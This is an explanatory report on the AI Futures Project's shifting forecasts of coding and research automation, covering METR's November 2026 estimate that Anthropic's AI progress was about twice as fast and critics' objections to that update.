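The forecasts moved later during 2025. The December model put the date of full coding automation three to five years later than the original model had, largely because the authors now expected AI to help less with research before it fully automated coding. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that his own forecast had moved by about two years, from 2027 to 2029.

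By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. The project gave several reasons for moving its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one.

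A rough calculation shows how much each change contributes. Starting from an 80% horizon of one hour, AI needs 12.6 doublings to reach three working years and 11 to reach one. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 19 months over 12.6 doublings, and lowering the requirement from three working years to one saves about six more. So about a quarter of the saving comes from a new opinion about what the milestone requires, not from faster progress. The actual revision was smaller, about a year and a half, because the full model does not assume a constant doubling time.

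The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output and moved his AC date one month earlier to account for progress at 75% of AI 2027's pace. The stretched scenario therefore had very little influence on his final date, even though it is the easiest method to explain.

Lifland moved his dates later than the new model's to allow for errors in it. His range was especially wide, with a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after October 2070. He had also moved his dates later than the original model's, and by August he thought his median of 2030 looked closer to the truth than that model's December 2028. Halstead thought the new model was too confident and put the chance of AC by January 2030 at 60% instead of the model's 70%.

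The August dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### The evidence behind the November update

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its AI. METR's staff had worked at the company for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

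METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lifland and colleagues read this as AI multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. One way to get that number is to count only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to the baseline pace of 1 gives about 1.7.

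The project had considered that result very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The December 2025 model had moved the authors' dates later largely because they expected less speedup from AI, so METR's estimate challenged the assumption behind their biggest revision.

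To update the model, the authors filtered its simulated futures. Suppose the model produces 10,000 futures, each with different values for its uncertain quantities, and in 300 of them AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The forecaster discards the other 9,700 and uses the 300 to forecast what happens next. This filtering applies Bayes' rule to all the uncertain quantities at once, so nobody has to decide by hand how fast research taste must be improving.

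In the futures where AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May moved the median later, because in most futures that matched only the November figure, the speedup grew faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

They compared the result with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
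| Filtered model, matching November only | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research help per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's model of AI improving itself | some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

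The authors all concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed more, because three months earlier his median for AC, which comes before SAR, had been January 2030.

### Behind schedule and ahead of it

In August, AI progress was at 70–90% of AI 2027's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the August figure averages many measures and the November one covers only one.

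AI's contribution to software research was behind pace in February, and in August it was much further behind than the other measures. Surprisingly, a closely related measure was ahead three months later. AI was improving during those months, but METR's estimate covers the period since October 2025, so much of the acceleration had probably begun before either grading. The assessment of AI's contribution changed mainly because someone had looked inside a company.

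The units also differ. In AI 2027, AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.9 at the end of 2026. The 1.7 for November applies to all progress, including the part that comes from additional computing power, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean slower software research. If, for illustration, half of progress came from computing power and AI did not speed up that half, software research would have to be moving 2.4 times as fast to produce 1.7 overall.

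A pace multiplier from one measure does not carry over to the rest of a scenario, even when the measure is as important as the one behind the November 2026 result. That result came 19 months after AI 2027 was published and was five months ahead of the scenario, which means 24 months of progress in 19, a pace of 1.26. If the whole scenario had moved at that pace, the superhuman coder would have arrived in October 2026, but OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them that month.

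### The critics' case

The redactions in METR's assessment are one weak point. According to METR, Anthropic said they were meant to protect information that could help competitors. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so investors also had an interest in how fast it was improving.

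Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence for it. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that document put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be above it. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

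METR disclosed that its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but much of the unpublished evidence was ambiguous, so its existence alone should not change an outsider's forecast much.

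The published numbers are consistent with a smaller effect. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would hardly have been a surprise.

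Filtering the model to match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster had given a real acceleration of that size a 4% chance, and thinks METR's finding is ten times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it is not. The probability of a real acceleration then rises to 29%. To reach 68%, the finding would have to be 50 times as likely. A forecaster can reasonably end up above 50%, but only by trusting METR's estimate heavily or deciding that the original 4% was too low.

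Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong in some way. They tried different inputs and changes to its structure, but could not settle on an explanation. This weakens the filtered forecast, because the remaining futures still follow the model's rules. If those rules are wrong about what happens after AI starts to speed up research, discarding futures cannot correct them. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency, and that modelling errors are possible but very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Most of the simpler methods also point to 2027, which gives those conclusions some support, though several rely on data from the same company.

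Staff surveys are another weak point. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's 2025 trial of developers had also shown that accurate answers are hard to get.

The authors reply that exaggeration distorts the trend little unless it is growing. If staff always report twice the true benefit, the doubling time stays the same and AC arrives only one doubling later than the surveys suggest. But the two surveys behind the trend are not directly comparable. The first figure, 1.25, was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second, 4, was a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth could come from that change. Kokotajlo partly allowed for this by using a doubling time of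 five months. The surveys implied about two months before he corrected for an unusually strong model. In November the authors again warned that self-reports might be too optimistic, although extrapolating from them gave the latest date of any method in the table.

People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what follows from it. Davidson, whose model the authors used, moved strongly towards an earlier date for automated research. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson is less confident than the authors that progress will then keep accelerating. Continued acceleration requires better AI to provide more research labour, more labour to produce more research, and more research to produce better AI. METR's findings are strong evidence for the first of these links but only slight evidence for the second, because a shortage of computing power could still cap progress at several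 times its current speed. This uncertainty matters more for the TED-AI forecast, a 35–65% chance before 2028, than for the SAR forecast, because a quick step from SAR to TED-AI depends on continued acceleration.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Mowshowitz also thinks METR's report justified only a small update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. On this view, the many forecasters who made a large update were correcting for having given too little weight to the companies' statements.
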